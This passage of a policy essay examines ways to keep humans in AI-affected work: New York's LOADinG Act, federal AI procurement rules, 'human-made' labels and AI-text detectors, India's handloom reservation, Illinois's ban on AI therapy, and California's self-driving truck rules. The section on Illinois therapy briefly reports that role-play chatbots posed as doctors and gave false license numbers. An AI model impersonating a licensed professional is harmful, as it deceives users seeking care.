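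Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2024, but the human-review and purchasing rules never took effect. On February 14, 2025, she signed an amendment that removed them, according to Byte Back's *New York LOADinG Act Amended*. A second law restored a form of human review in December 2025, and another amendment repealed it two months later, according to the Manhattan Institute's *New York’s LOADinG Act*. No supplier ever had to hire a reviewer because of these rules. The governor and legislative leaders negotiated both amendments privately, so the public record doesn't explain why they dropped the rules.

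The remaining law protects government employees by barring agencies from using AI in ways that displace staff or transfer their existing duties to an AI system. The New York State Senate (2026) extended this protection, which expires in July 2028, to employees of counties, cities, towns and villages. The law keeps people in some jobs, but it gives no advantage to a private contractor that employs reviewers. The legislature also dropped an earlier ban on giving AI future duties that employees would ordinarily perform, so an agency may be able to run a new program on AI from the start.

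The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that opposes these protections, argues that they block useful automation even when nobody would lose their job or pay. It has found no published legal disputes under the law, though such cases often stay private for a year or more.

The law also requires a yearly public inventory of AI systems that directly affect the public. The first, published on December 30, 2025, listed 19 programs from only 13 of roughly 100 agencies, according to New York Focus' *New York Is struggling to track its own AI use* (2026). The state's technology office hadn't independently checked the entries. The Department of Motor Vehicles left out facial recognition software it has used since 2010. The children's services agency didn't appear, although it had publicized a subcontractor's use of AI to monitor and train caseworkers.

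Outsiders can't tell why an agency is missing from the inventory, just as they can't tell why audits are missing under New York City's hiring law. The agency may even have asked to keep its systems secret. Subcontractors are a particular problem for purchasing rules, because a government can't require human review of a system it doesn't know its suppliers are using.

The New York State Senate (2025) also defined AI to exclude software that follows fixed rules, so the inventory could miss a system like PxDx. There is also little sign that agencies require human review on their own. Government Technology reports that an audit by the State Comptroller found four agencies had no formal requirements for human oversight of AI. The next inventory is due on December 30, 2026.

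### Federal rules on buying AI

US federal rules for buying AI do not generally require a human to make decisions. They appear in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget that applies to new contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025. The memo mainly covers competition, data rights, privacy and performance, and directs agencies to favor American AI.

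The memo sets some conditions for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is the main basis for decisions with significant effects on people, such as access to housing, credit or government services. Contracts for these systems must meet the minimum practices in a companion memo. Those practices include staff training, safeguards that let people intervene, and remedies or appeals, according to the National Law Review. An agency could meet these conditions with a system that decides every case by itself, as long as trained staff could step in and people could appeal. The agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would seriously obstruct the agency's work.

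OMB also exempts AI that a contractor chooses to use when the contract doesn't call for it. Suppose an agency hires a company to process grant applications. One bidder has employees read them for $50 each, and another has AI read them for $20 each. If the contract doesn't mention AI, the memo's conditions on buying AI don't apply to the second bidder. OMB tells agencies to consider requiring contractors to disclose such uses but doesn't mandate it, so an agency that doesn't ask may pay for delegation without knowing it.

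### Whether contractor rules change firms

The best evidence that purchasing conditions can change firms comes from civil rights policy. A 1965 executive order required federal contractors to take active steps to recruit minority workers, and it normally covered all of a contractor's workplaces, including those that did no government work. In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017), Conrad Miller compared workplaces that came under the order, or left it, at different times. In the first five years after a workplace came under the order, the Black share of its employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points. The share kept rising at a similar pace after firms stopped being contractors.

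Miller argues that this happened partly because the order led employers to screen applicants better. The improvements were useful even without a federal contract, so firms had no reason to abandon them. This fits Nelson and Winter's view that firms keep their routines over time. Human review would probably not last as long, because a freight firm that lost its public contract would save money by dismissing its reviewers unless they paid for themselves.

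Purchasing conditions can also end quickly. President Trump revoked the 1965 order in January 2025, almost 60 years after President Johnson signed it, and he did not need a vote in Congress. A firm deciding whether to train reviewers for public work has to consider how long the government will keep requiring them.

Other firms have won reserved contracts without changing much. US agencies set aside some contracts for certain small businesses, including those that disabled veterans own and run. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, investigated ten firms in the veterans' program and found that they had obtained about $100 million in contracts through fraud or abuse. One passed a $900,000 furniture contract to a company where the owner's wife worked, which passed it to the manufacturer that delivered the furniture.

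GAO chose these cases because they looked suspicious, so they don't show how common fronts are. But setting up a front was easy. In 2010 GAO's investigators invented four firms and applied in their names to a program for businesses in poor areas. The government certified three of them, including one that listed the Alamo, the historic Texas fort, as its main office.

A rule that required human decisions would encourage similar fronts. A small company with a well-staffed review office could win the contract and send the cases to an automated subcontractor. Its payroll would look right, and its reviewers would be real and properly trained. An inspector would have to follow individual cases through every subcontractor to find out who had decided them.

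## Labels for human-made work

Private customers can also pay for human work. But a reader can't inspect a publisher's files the way a government can inspect a contractor's, and can't tell from a finished novel how much of it came from AI. A label can supply that information if readers trust it.

Suppose a writer needs $20,000 to live on while writing a novel, and a publisher can produce an AI novel for $1,000. Each novel sells 3,000 copies and earns $5 a copy, so the AI novel makes $14,000 and the human one loses $5,000. If readers trust a "human-made" label enough to pay $2 more, the human novel makes $1,000 and the writer can start another. The AI novel is still far more profitable, so the label keeps the writer in business but doesn't stop publishers from producing more AI novels. If readers trust the label only enough to pay $1 more, the writer loses $2,000. In the earlier label example,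 honest makers gave up when over a quarter of the labels were fake.

### What counts as human-made

In March 2026, BBC News found at least eight competing schemes for labeling work made without AI, according to PetaPixel's *The Race to Find a Universal ‘No AI’ Logo is On* (2026). The labels appear on films, books, marketing materials and websites. Amna Khan, a consumer expert at Manchester Metropolitan University, told the BBC that the competing definitions confuse consumers.

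Some schemes check nothing, such as human-made.it, which offers free badges made by a designer in Pennsylvania. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organization, licenses a mark to authors who sign a declaration, according to its *Human Authored FAQ*. Proudly Human, a company founded by Australia's former chief scientist Alan Finkel, examines the work for a fee. Its rules in the table come from BriefGlance's *Human-Certified* (2026).

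| Scheme | What counts as human-made | Permitted tools | Evidence | Penalty for misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| human-made.it | Work that nobody created with AI or took from another creator | Grammar, accessibility and non-generative editing tools | None, though the public can report misuse | None listed |
| Authors Guild | Text by people, apart from a trifling amount | Spelling and grammar corrections; outlining at a very high level | Identity check and signed license | Damages for breach of license or trademark infringement, and possible fraud claims |
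| Proudly Human | Work with no sentences that AI wrote or rewrote | Spelling, grammar, transcription and early brainstorming | Identity check, pledge, AI detectors, legal declaration and later audits | None listed |

The definitions are hardest to apply when a person writes every sentence but AI supplies the ideas. The Authors Guild's terms originally allowed AI for brainstorming and outlining. After authors raised concerns, the Guild removed both words because a detailed outline could replace human creativity, according to its *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms*. The Guild now considers AI-developed plots and characters outside the spirit of the mark. But the definition still covers only the text, so it's unclear whether an author who followed an AI's chapter plan would break the license.

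The Writers' Union of Canada launched a mark also called "Human Authored" in November 2026. It allows authors to use AI for research and outlining, according to Entangled Text's *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026). A reader who sees "Human Authored" on two books would have to look up both sets of rules to know whether the labels mean the same thing.

Other schemes set a minimum percentage of human work. Not By AI's founder, Allen Hsu, tells Dragovic in *Championing Authenticity in the AI Era* that creators can use its badge if they estimate that people made at least 90 percent of the content. A planned scheme called Authortegrity set the minimum at 50 percent, according to Writer Beware's *Dear Author, Are You Human?*. In an 80,000-word novel, AI could write about 8,000 words under the first rule and 40,000 under the second. Not By AI also permits AI translation,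 while the Guild requires a separate certificate for a translation.

Musicians have proposed a much stricter standard, the Certificate of Embodied Production. Its promoters write in Hypebot that it covers recordings made without generative AI, pitch correction or grid correction, which moves notes onto an exact beat. It would exclude a singer who fixed one flat note with software. Buyers who only want to avoid AI music may not care whether a recording was corrected in these ways.

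SigmaLive's *Global push for human-made certification grows* reports that the AI researcher Sasha Luccioni thinks a simple division between AI and AI-free no longer works because AI is part of so many tools. According to Entangled Text, Austrian publishers likewise rejected an AI-free sticker as unworkable and instead adopted a model contract that requires disclosure. A publisher can enforce such a contract against an author, but the disclosure helps readers only if the publisher passes it on.

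### What the schemes check

A free badge might reassure people who already know the artist, but a stranger could put the same badge on AI work in a minute. Not By AI asks free users for a pledge and paying users for evidence of their process, such as hand-drawn drafts or Photoshop layers. This evidence makes cheating harder, although a cheat could also generate rough drafts with AI.

In August 2023, the publishing commentator Jane Friedman found several books on Amazon under her name that she hadn't written and that appeared to be AI output. The Authors Guild's identity check would make it hard for an impostor to certify such books. The Guild says it also lists certified titles in a public database and limits authors to ten new ones a year unless they get special permission.

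An identity check can't catch a real author who uses AI to write a third of a book. The Guild says it knows of no truly reliable test for AI-generated text, so it depends on monitoring, reports and the threat of legal action. In a reply to critics, it points out that publishers also rely on authors' signed promises that their work is original. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because someone who suspects plagiarism can look for the original passage, while AI-generated text usually has none.

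Suppose the mark adds $500 to a book's earnings and a court would award $20,000 for misusing it. A non-member who pays the Guild's $10 fee gains $490 by cheating, so cheating is unprofitable only if the chance of losing in court exceeds about 2.5 percent. Even that may be hard to reach, because proof often depends on the cheat's carelessness. In 2025, readers of a self-published fantasy romance found a chatbot's note explaining that it had rewritten a passage in another novelist's style. A cheat can avoid that mistake by reading the book once before publishing it.

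Enforcement is also expensive. The Guild expects it could easily cost six figures. Members pay nothing extra, and $100,000 would use up the fees from 10,000 titles by non-members.

Finkel argues that self-certification isn't enough. Proudly Human, which has certified a book of Pope Leo XIV's early speeches, promises an audit that ACU's *Australia’s former Chief Scientist says AI a threat to human creativity* describes as a rigorous forensic study. But certifying an author's first book costs only $10, which buys 20 minutes of work at $30 an hour. Reading an 80,000-word novel at 250 words a minute takes more than five hours. Unless someone subsidizes them, the audits must rely mostly on software and the author's declarations.

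Proudly Human also certifies whole organizations. In April 2026, it announced its first certified publisher, Quibble, a reading app that screens its own manuscripts (Proudly Human, 2026). According to another release, Proudly Human also certified all the podcasts, training and books from a management-training company. Certifying an organization takes less work than checking every item, but the label depends on the organization's own checks. A publisher that sells more by accepting doubtful manuscripts has a reason to relax those checks.

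The British company Books by People examines how an author worked. According to its *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World*, the checks cover the author's account of writing the book, the manuscript's history and what the company calls signature analysis. Publishers Weekly (2025) reports that it also reviews publishers' editorial processes. Years of dated drafts and letters from an editor would be harder to fake than a finished text. However, an honest author who deletes old drafts, or a new writer without an editor, would have trouble proving that the work is their own.

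### Whether buyers pay more

Authors clearly want these labels. *Human Authored* (Dillon, 2026) reports that the UK Society of Authors' scheme attracted over 1,400 authors and more than 2,000 books in its first six months. These registrations show only that authors hope the label will help, since they would join a cheap scheme even if readers paid nothing extra. Comparing sales of the same books with and without the label would give better evidence of whether it does.

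Researchers also have to separate a premium for human work from a penalty for AI work. Suppose people bid £5 for a print of unknown origin. If they bid £7 when told that a person made it and £5 when told that AI did, a human artist gains £2 from a label. If they instead bid £5 for the human print and £3 for the AI one, the gap is still £2, but the artist gains nothing from the label unless buyers assume that unlabeled work came from AI. That assumption will become more reasonable as AI work fills the market.

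*Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (Zhang and Gosline, 2023) tested both effects on advertising and campaign messages. People rated a message more highly when they knew a human expert had written it, but learning that AI was involved didn't change their ratings. That supports a premium for human work. But people who didn't know the source preferred the AI messages, and labeling the human ones only narrowed the gap.

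Horton, White and Iyengar (2023) ran six experiments with 2,965 people for *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*. Participants valued art less when the researchers labeled it as AI-made, even if they couldn't tell it from human art. Art may differ from advertising, since people often care who painted a picture but rarely who wrote a slogan. In both studies, people mainly gave opinions rather than spending their own money.

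*Valuing AI Art*, a plan completed on June 7, 2026 by researchers at Newcastle University and Hamburg University of Technology, describes an experiment with real money. Each participant gets £12 to bid for ten items, either art prints or mugs printed with haikus. One group is told that its prints are human-made and another that its prints come from AI, and two more groups are told the same about mugs. The researchers then sort bidders into fours and choose one of the ten auctions to carry out. The highest bidder gets the item and pays the second-highest bid.

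This rule gives people a reason to bid honestly. Someone who values a print at £6 but bids £4 could lose it to a bid of £5, even though £5 would have been a bargain for them. If they bid £8 instead, they could have to pay £7, which is more than the print is worth to them. In a survey, people can name any price without having to pay it.

The researchers also try to keep quality from affecting the comparison. They first ask people to guess which items AI made and keep only the ones people can't reliably classify. They then match human and AI items by how much other people say they would pay without knowing the source. A difference in bids should therefore come mainly from what participants learn about an item's origin.

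The plan contains no results on what people pay for the labeled items. Its design also can't separate a premium for human work from a penalty for AI work, because every group learns the source. Adding a group that isn't told the source would make this possible. The choice of items also limits what the study can show, since real buyers may pay less for AI art they can recognize without a label.

An earlier pre-test shows why buyers need a label. Participants estimated the chance that each image was human-made, and their estimates were off by an average of 43.5 percentage points. Answering 50 percent every time would have given an average error of 50 points.

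### How far detectors can help

The best text detectors are much better than these participants. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, compared three commercial detectors and one free one on texts of different kinds and lengths. Pangram, a commercial detector, almost never mistook human text for AI text or AI text for human text. It was the only one that could keep the share of human texts wrongly flagged to 0.5 percent without missing much more AI text. The free detector did far worse, so a labeling scheme's accuracy depends heavily on which detector it uses.

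AI models have improved a lot since that test. The Reuters Institute also notes that Pangram can fail on text from base models, which are language models that haven't yet been trained to act as chatbots. Pangram works better on long texts than on short ones, and gives mixed percentages when a person and an AI wrote different passages. Enforcing a label that permits only a very small amount of AI text requires identifying these mixed books.

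Even a very accurate detector will wrongly flag some human-written books. If the 2,000 books in the British scheme were all human-written, a detector with a 0.5 percent error rate would wrongly flag ten of them. If Proudly Human used three detectors with that error rate and rejected a book whenever any one of them flagged it, it could wrongly reject up to 30. Requiring all three to agree would reduce wrongful rejections but let more AI books through. Proudly Human has an appeals process, though a $10 fee hardly covers the time an appeal takes.

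Cheats can also buy the same detectors. An author could run a chapter through Pangram, rewrite the passages it flags and submit the book once it passes. A good detector still slows cheating, and may be enough to keep out people who want to publish hundreds of AI books without doing any work.

In *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (The Book (and Bird) Room, 2026), an organizer of the Canadian scheme objects to the demand for absolute proof and criticizes people who secretly feed prize-winning writing into detectors and publicly denounce the writers. The concern about false accusations is fair, but a system built on trust among writers gives readers who have never met the author little reason to believe the label.

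Music detectors have a similar weakness. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges* (Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin, 2025), researchers at the streaming company Deezer reported 99.8 percent accuracy for a detector. They warned that this score could mislead, because a detector may fail if someone alters the audio or generates it with an AI system that was missing from the training data.

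Unlabeled AI music can pass as human-made for a while. In the summer of 2025, a band called the Velvet Sundown gained more than a million monthly listeners on Spotify, and an account in its name denied using AI. Deezer flagged the songs as AI-generated, and the band's Spotify page later described it as a "synthetic music project". A detector can therefore expose a crude fake, but the case doesn't show how many listeners would have paid more for a human band, because they streamed the songs for free or through a subscription.

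### What a provenance record proves

Another approach is to record where a file came from. Content Credentials, based on the C2PA standard, attach a signed record to a photo, video or other file. If someone changes the file afterwards, the signature no longer matches. The International Press Telecommunications Council describes this as a way to confirm a file's source and technical integrity.

The signature shows who signed the work but not how they made it. According to its policy, IPTC checks certain information about a news publisher before adding the publisher's certificate to a list of verified publishers. A reader can then confirm that an article came from that publisher. The signature would be just as valid if the publisher had a chatbot write the article.

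A camera's record can be more informative because the camera signs each photo when it takes it, though someone could still photograph an AI image on a screen. Software could record every keystroke of a novel, but a person can type out an AI's text. Provenance records are therefore better at preventing one person from impersonating another than at proving that a person did the creative work.

### What organic food suggests

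Organic labels, which also identify a production method that buyers can't see, have been used for much longer. *Changes in Retail Organic Price Premiums from 2004 to 2010* (Carlson and Jaenicke, 2016) found that in American shops in 2010, organic spinach cost 7 percent more than ordinary spinach and organic eggs cost 82 percent more than ordinary eggs. Organic food shows that a label can support a separate market for decades, and that the premium varies a lot between products. These figures don't predict what people will pay for a human-written book, though, because many buyers think organic food is healthier.

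Organic certification is also much more demanding than the Guild's mark. In the United States, a farm keeps records of its seeds, fields and sales, and an inspector normally visits every year. Certifiers must test samples from at least 5 percent of the operations they certify. A residue test can find a banned pesticide, much as a detector may find AI text, but a clean result doesn't prove that a farmer followed the rules all season.

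These checks didn't stop Randy Constant, a Missouri farmer who sold over $142 million of grain between 2010 and 2017, most of it falsely labeled as organic. He had certified fields and passed off grain from elsewhere as their harvest. In 2019 a court sentenced him to more than ten years in prison, which may deter others.

Inspectors can catch this kind of fraud with arithmetic. A farm with 1,000 certified acres that yield 100 bushels each can't honestly sell 300,000 bushels of its own organic grain. An American rule that took effect in 2024 requires inspectors to make this comparison and to trace shipments back through the supply chain. It also requires certifiers to inspect some farms without warning.

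The Guild's annual limit works a little like this comparison. An author who registered ten 80,000-word novels in a year would have written about 2,200 words every day, which is possible but deserves a closer look. The limit wouldn't catch someone who registered two AI novels a year. Unlike grain, which takes up land, an AI novel leaves no shortage for an auditor to measure. The nearest equivalent would be a surprise request for an author's notes and dated drafts, or a conversation about why the author cut a particular chapter, and a $10 fee would not easily cover either.

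### What customers can't see

Labels seem most promising for books, music and crafts, where buyers may value the maker's work for its own sake. Governments can support such labels, as India does with its Handloom Mark for cloth. An author who sells directly to regular readers, or a musician who performs live, can also give customers evidence that their work is human-made that no certificate could provide. Even a small market could support the people in it, as long as enough buyers keep paying.

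Most of the decisions in the earlier cases don't reach customers as products. A freight customer can see that a delivery arrived but not whether anyone reviewed the AI's choice of carrier. A patient may receive a letter with a doctor's name on it without knowing whether the doctor read the file. A company could advertise human review, and some customers would probably pay for it, since people already pay extra for fair-trade coffee without seeing the farms. But the certifier would have to test whether the reviewers corrected errors, which would cost much more than checking a book.

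A label would do even less for hiring tools, since rejected applicants don't buy them. If 1,000 applicants would each pay $5 for a careful human reader, that $5,000 has no effect on an employer who prefers a $500 automated service. A label could help the employer attract applicants who dislike automated screening, though someone who urgently needs a job may apply anyway.

Even a perfectly reliable book label would not cover most of a publisher's decisions. The Authors Guild certifies only the text of a book, so a publisher could sell only novels with the Human Authored mark and still use AI to choose which manuscripts to buy, set royalties and reject authors' complaints.

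## Work reserved for people: Indian handlooms, therapy and driving

A label leaves customers free to buy the cheaper machine-made product. A government can also take that product off the market by banning the use of machines for certain work. Firms that employ people for that work then have no lawful automated competitors whose prices they must match. They can still lose business to firms that break the law and to substitutes that the ban doesn't cover.

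### India's reserved cloth

India has reserved some textiles for hand weavers since 1950. The government admitted that handlooms were at a disadvantage against mills and power looms in an open market, but handlooms employed millions of people. After repeated lawsuits over the early rules, Parliament passed *The Handlooms (Reservation of Articles for Production) Act, 1985*, which took effect in March 1986. Power-loom owners also challenged the new law, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1993.

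The Act lets the government list articles that only handlooms may make. A power loom is one that runs on mechanical power, and a handloom is any other loom. An inspector therefore only has to check for a motor, without judging how much of the work the weaver does. Anyone already making a newly listed article on power looms has three months to stop.

The first list under the Act had 22 articles, and the government cut it to 11 in 1996. The current list comes from an order of September 3, 2008, according to the People's Archive of Rural India's summary of the 1985 Act. It includes certain saris, lungis, towels, blankets and shawls. Under the *Handlooms (Reservation Of Articles For Production) Rules 1986*, as Court Kutchehry reproduces them, an advisory committee must review the list at least once a year. The committee considers which articles handlooms make for mass consumption, which they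 have traditionally made and how many jobs a reservation would create.

Officers can search a workshop, inspect its books and seize cloth or looms, but they must return what they seized if no prosecution begins within six months. Since June 16, 2026, an offender has faced up to three months in prison, a fine of 10,000 to 25,000 rupees for each loom, or both. The offender also forfeits the cloth and the loom unless the court finds a reason not to take them.

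Suppose an owner could earn an extra 20,000 rupees a year from each power loom by weaving reserved towels, and the loom is worth 75,000 rupees. A conviction with the maximum fine of 25,000 rupees and the loss of the loom would cost the owner 100,000 rupees, so cheating pays unless the yearly chance of conviction exceeds 20 percent. If the court lets the owner keep the loom, the chance has to exceed 80 percent. This leaves out prison, which may deter owners more than the fine does.

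Power-loom owners can legally avoid some of the Act's restrictions. If an order reserves only cotton towels, a power-loom owner may be free to weave a similar towel from a blend the order doesn't mention. The government can also let power looms make reserved articles for export when handlooms can't meet foreign demand.

Illegal copies are much harder to spot once they leave the workshop. Power-loom imitations of handwoven saris are common in Indian shops, and few buyers can tell the difference. In 2006 the government introduced the Handloom Mark, a label that certifies cloth as handwoven. It helps customers who care whether their sari is handwoven, but a dishonest trader can sew a genuine label onto power-loom cloth. Customers who only want a cheap towel also have no reason to look for the label.

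Officials set a yearly target for inspections and count the power looms they inspect, the police reports they file and the convictions that follow, according to Indiastat's *Physical and Financial Progress on Implementation of Handlooms*. These counts are a poor guide to how much reserved cloth power looms make. Convictions could be low because owners obey the law, because they hear about inspections in advance and weave something else that day, or because the courts are slow. Inspectors would learn more by buying a few hundred reserved towels in ordinary shops, asking textile experts which ones came from power looms, and tracing those back to the workshop.

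### Did reservation slow the decline?

India has counted its handloom workers four times since the Act took effect.

| Census | Weavers and allied workers | Average yearly change since the previous census |
|---|---|---|
| 1987–88 | 6.74 million | |
| 1995–96 | 6.55 million | −0.4% |
| 2009–10 | 4.33 million | −2.9% |
| 2019–20 | 3.52 million | −2.0% |

The number of Indian handloom workers has almost halved, so reservation didn't stop the decline, though it may have slowed it. Britain, which had no such policy, had roughly 240,000 handloom cotton weavers around 1820 and only a few thousand by the early 1860s. But wages in modern India have been low enough that hand weaving might have lasted longer there even without reservation.

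The timing of the decline gives mixed evidence on whether the list protected workers. Employment fell fastest after the government halved the list in 1996, but slowest between the first two censuses, when the Act was still under challenge in court for most of the period. India also opened its economy in the 1990s, which created other jobs for weavers and new competition for their cloth. Throughout, the government helped handlooms with cheap yarn and credit, so any benefit might have come from those subsidies instead. The counts are also hard to compare, because the latest census found more handloom households than the one before, but fewer workers.

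The 11 articles that the government released in 1996 could serve as a comparison group. Researchers could compare the change in the number of handlooms making them, from before the release to after, with the change for articles that stayed on the list. That could still mislead if handlooms had already mostly stopped making the released articles, or if weavers switched from those articles to reserved ones.

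Reservation probably kept some weavers in business, but the census totals can't show how many. It did not make them prosperous. In the latest census, about two-thirds of handloom households earned less than 5,000 rupees a month, or around $70.

### Therapy in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since August 1, 2025, bars anyone from offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Act defines therapy as a service to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioral health. The state can fine an offender up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing.

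Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping notes, though they need the client's written consent if the AI works from a recorded session. They may not let it talk with clients therapeutically, make therapeutic decisions on its own, or detect emotions or mental states. The last ban probably rules out software that warns a therapist when a client sounds suicidal.

AI may draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. As under the insurance laws, this review can be nominal, because the Act doesn't require a minimum review time or a record of what the therapist changed. The ban on AI holding therapeutic conversations is stricter, since a therapist can't satisfy it by signing a transcript afterwards.

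Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont now also ban AI therapy chatbots, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026).

### How a therapist becomes a self-care app

The Illinois ban doesn't apply to religious counseling, peer support, or public self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. Meditation apps such as Calm can therefore stay on the market, as Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) explains.

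A chatbot company can try to get the same treatment by describing its product differently. Shastri (2025), in *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda as if it's*, reports that Earkick at first avoided calling its panda chatbot a therapist, then adopted the word because users searched for it. In September 2025, the company replaced "empathetic AI counselor" on its website with "chatbot for self care" and kept serving Illinois. Its chief executive said that the app doesn't diagnose anyone and called the Illinois law "very muddy".

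Slingshot AI marketed Ash, a rival app, as the "first AI designed for therapy" and blocked new users in Illinois after the law passed. In slides published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the company calls Ash a "consumer wellbeing app". That description matters to federal regulators too, because the FDA doesn't regulate chatbots presented as wellness tools, as the health law scholar Sara Gerke points out in the Institute of Government and Public Affairs' *Q&A with Sara Gerke on Illinois being first state to ban AI*.

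Rewording a website costs almost nothing, and the expected fine may also be small. Suppose an app has 50,000 subscribers in Illinois and charges each of them $10 a month, which brings in $6 million a year. If the state treats the whole app as one violation, the maximum fine of $10,000 is less than a day's revenue. If each conversation counts as a violation, the fines could bankrupt the company. The Act doesn't define a violation, and Illinois doesn't appear to have announced any fines yet. Gerke doubts that $10,000 is enough to deter companies.

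Relabeling an app doesn't necessarily put it outside the law, because the law defines therapy by what a service is for. Inspectors could test an app by posing as users. In *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose* (White, 2026), a reporter did this with companion and role-playing chatbots that claimed to be doctors. Characters on five websites gave a false Pennsylvania medical license number when asked for one. An Illinois inspector could describe panic attacks to a self-care app and see whether it offered a treatment plan.

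ChatGPT might also fall under Illinois's definition of therapy. AEI's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy* calls general chatbots a blind spot, because many people use them for therapy although nobody sells them for it. If Illinois applied its definition strictly, it would have to stop the most popular chatbots from comforting people. If it goes by how products are marketed, the ban mainly removes those sold as therapy.

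Companion apps are another substitute. Character.AI hosted characters that presented themselves as psychologists and therapists, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Illinois and other states investigated the company after a lawsuit over a child's suicide, and found possible violations of consumer protection and privacy law. Those laws let a state act against false claims to be a therapist without defining therapy, but they don't reserve the work for people.

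### A person in the cab

DiFeliciantonio (2026) reports in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* that California was the only state that prohibited large self-driving vehicles until 2026, partly because unions feared for their members' jobs. The legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 to require a trained human operator in self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both.

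California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lifted the prohibition on April 28, 2026, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A manufacturer must test its trucks for 500,000 miles with a safety driver aboard, then for another 500,000 miles without one, before it can apply to operate commercially. According to FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?*, 100,000 of the required miles must be in California.

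Ten trucks that each drive 100,000 miles a year would finish a phase in six months. California therefore requires a driver only while a manufacturer gathers its first safety evidence, so the rule preserves few jobs for long. In August 2026, Kodiak received the first permit to test heavy trucks (Herger, 2026, *US Drivers' Union Sues California DMV About Autonomous Truck Regulation*).

The Teamsters union sued the DMV and other state agencies that month to block the rules, which it called "an existential threat" to hundreds of thousands of jobs. The suit is part of wider resistance that Chenoweth (2026) describes in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*.

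A permanent requirement for a driver would be unusually easy to enforce, since a police officer can see whether anyone is in the seat. It would also remove most of the reason to automate, because a carrier that bought a self-driving system would still have to pay the driver. Drivers' pay and benefits make up roughly two-fifths of the cost of running an American truck, or about 90 cents of the $2.25 cost per mile.

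But the officer can't see whether the person is in control. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety operator was looking at a phone. In 2025 the truck company Aurora put a person back in the driver's seat of its driverless trucks in Texas at the manufacturer's request, but said the person wouldn't operate them. A carrier under a driver requirement could hire a low-paid attendant instead of a skilled driver, unless the law also specified the person's license and duties. To check whether the driver was supervising the truck, inspectors would need footage of the driver's eyes and a record of when the driver took over.

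Remote operation makes even a driver's presence hard to define. California sets license and training standards for remote drivers, who can steer a vehicle from elsewhere, and for remote assistants, who help it when it gets stuck. If one assistant covers 50 trucks at the same hourly pay as a driver, the labor cost per mile falls from 90 cents to less than two cents.

Suppose each truck independently needs help 1 percent of the time. With 50 trucks for each assistant, two or more will need help at once about 9 percent of the time. With ten trucks, that falls to about 0.4 percent. A rule that required "a human operator" without limiting the number of trucks per person would let carriers reduce oversight almost to nothing. Inspectors could enforce a limit by checking staff rosters and how long trucks waited for an answer. They would also have to plan for bad weather, when many trucks may need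 help at once.

### Bill Gates's "Human Reserved" jobs

In an August 2026 essay calling for taxes on tokens and robots, Bill Gates also proposed permanently reserving some work for people. He calls this work "Human Reserved" in *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, an abridged version of the essay. He compares it to a nature reserve, where people could build roads but choose not to, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Bill Gates' Take on Jobs and AI* (2026).

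The usual justification for rules on human oversight is that AI makes mistakes a person might catch, which becomes less convincing as AI improves. Gates's proposal would apply even if AI did the work better. His father had Alzheimer's disease, and Gates writes that no robot could or should have replaced the people who cared for him. He also thinks a robot shouldn't tell someone that they have an incurable disease, although there is no technical reason it couldn't.

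In an interview for Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), Gates names childcare and jury service as other candidates for work reserved for people. He would also protect some jobs temporarily because the people in them can't easily move to other work. His examples are manufacturing workers late in their careers and a 55-year-old who has always worked in construction. AI might enter such occupations gradually over years or decades.

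In education and mental health care, Gates would put a person in charge and let that person use AI. Illinois is stricter, because its therapists can't let an AI talk with clients even if they supervise it.

Gates told Axios that he could imagine reserving 40 percent of jobs at first "in a very extreme form", and that he couldn't get the figure any higher. His proposal is still an outline that doesn't settle who would choose the jobs, how long the protection would last or how governments would stop companies from cheating. He recognizes that a reserve makes the economy less efficient, but thinks a richer society will be able to afford "a little inefficiency".

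### What reservation costs

A reserve that protects anyone usually raises prices, because people need protection only where a machine is cheaper. In India, it raises the price of everyday cloth, since the advisory committee looks for articles that handlooms make for mass consumption. Many of the buyers are poor. Keeping every truck driver would give up a saving of as much as 90 cents a mile, less the cost of the self-driving system. Because trucking companies compete, they would probably pass much of that saving on to shops and their customers.

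Reserving work for people leaves some people without the service. Therapists are scarce and expensive in much of the United States, and a law that reserves therapy for human therapists doesn't help a person who can't get an appointment. Shastri describes a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that a team at Dartmouth College built to treat depression, anxiety and eating disorders. After eight weeks, users had meaningfully milder symptoms than people who didn't have it. The trial didn't compare Therabot with a human therapist, but for many people the realistic alternative is no treatment.

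The evidence for Ash is weaker. Slingshot worked with researchers from New York University to study 300 users, and reported less anxiety, depression and loneliness, according to ClearHealthCosts (2026). People often download such an app when they feel especially bad, and many would have improved anyway, so a fall in symptoms doesn't by itself show that Ash helped.

Therabot also shows how reserving work for people can exclude careful firms. In the trial, a person monitored every conversation and stepped in when the chatbot gave a harmful answer. An Illinois therapist who offered the same service would break the law, while a general chatbot that nobody monitors remains available. Nicholas Jacobson, who leads the research, complains that Illinois gives developers no clear way to prove that an app is safe. Users blocked by Ash see a similar complaint. The law may move people who can't afford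 a therapist from supervised AI to unsupervised AI.

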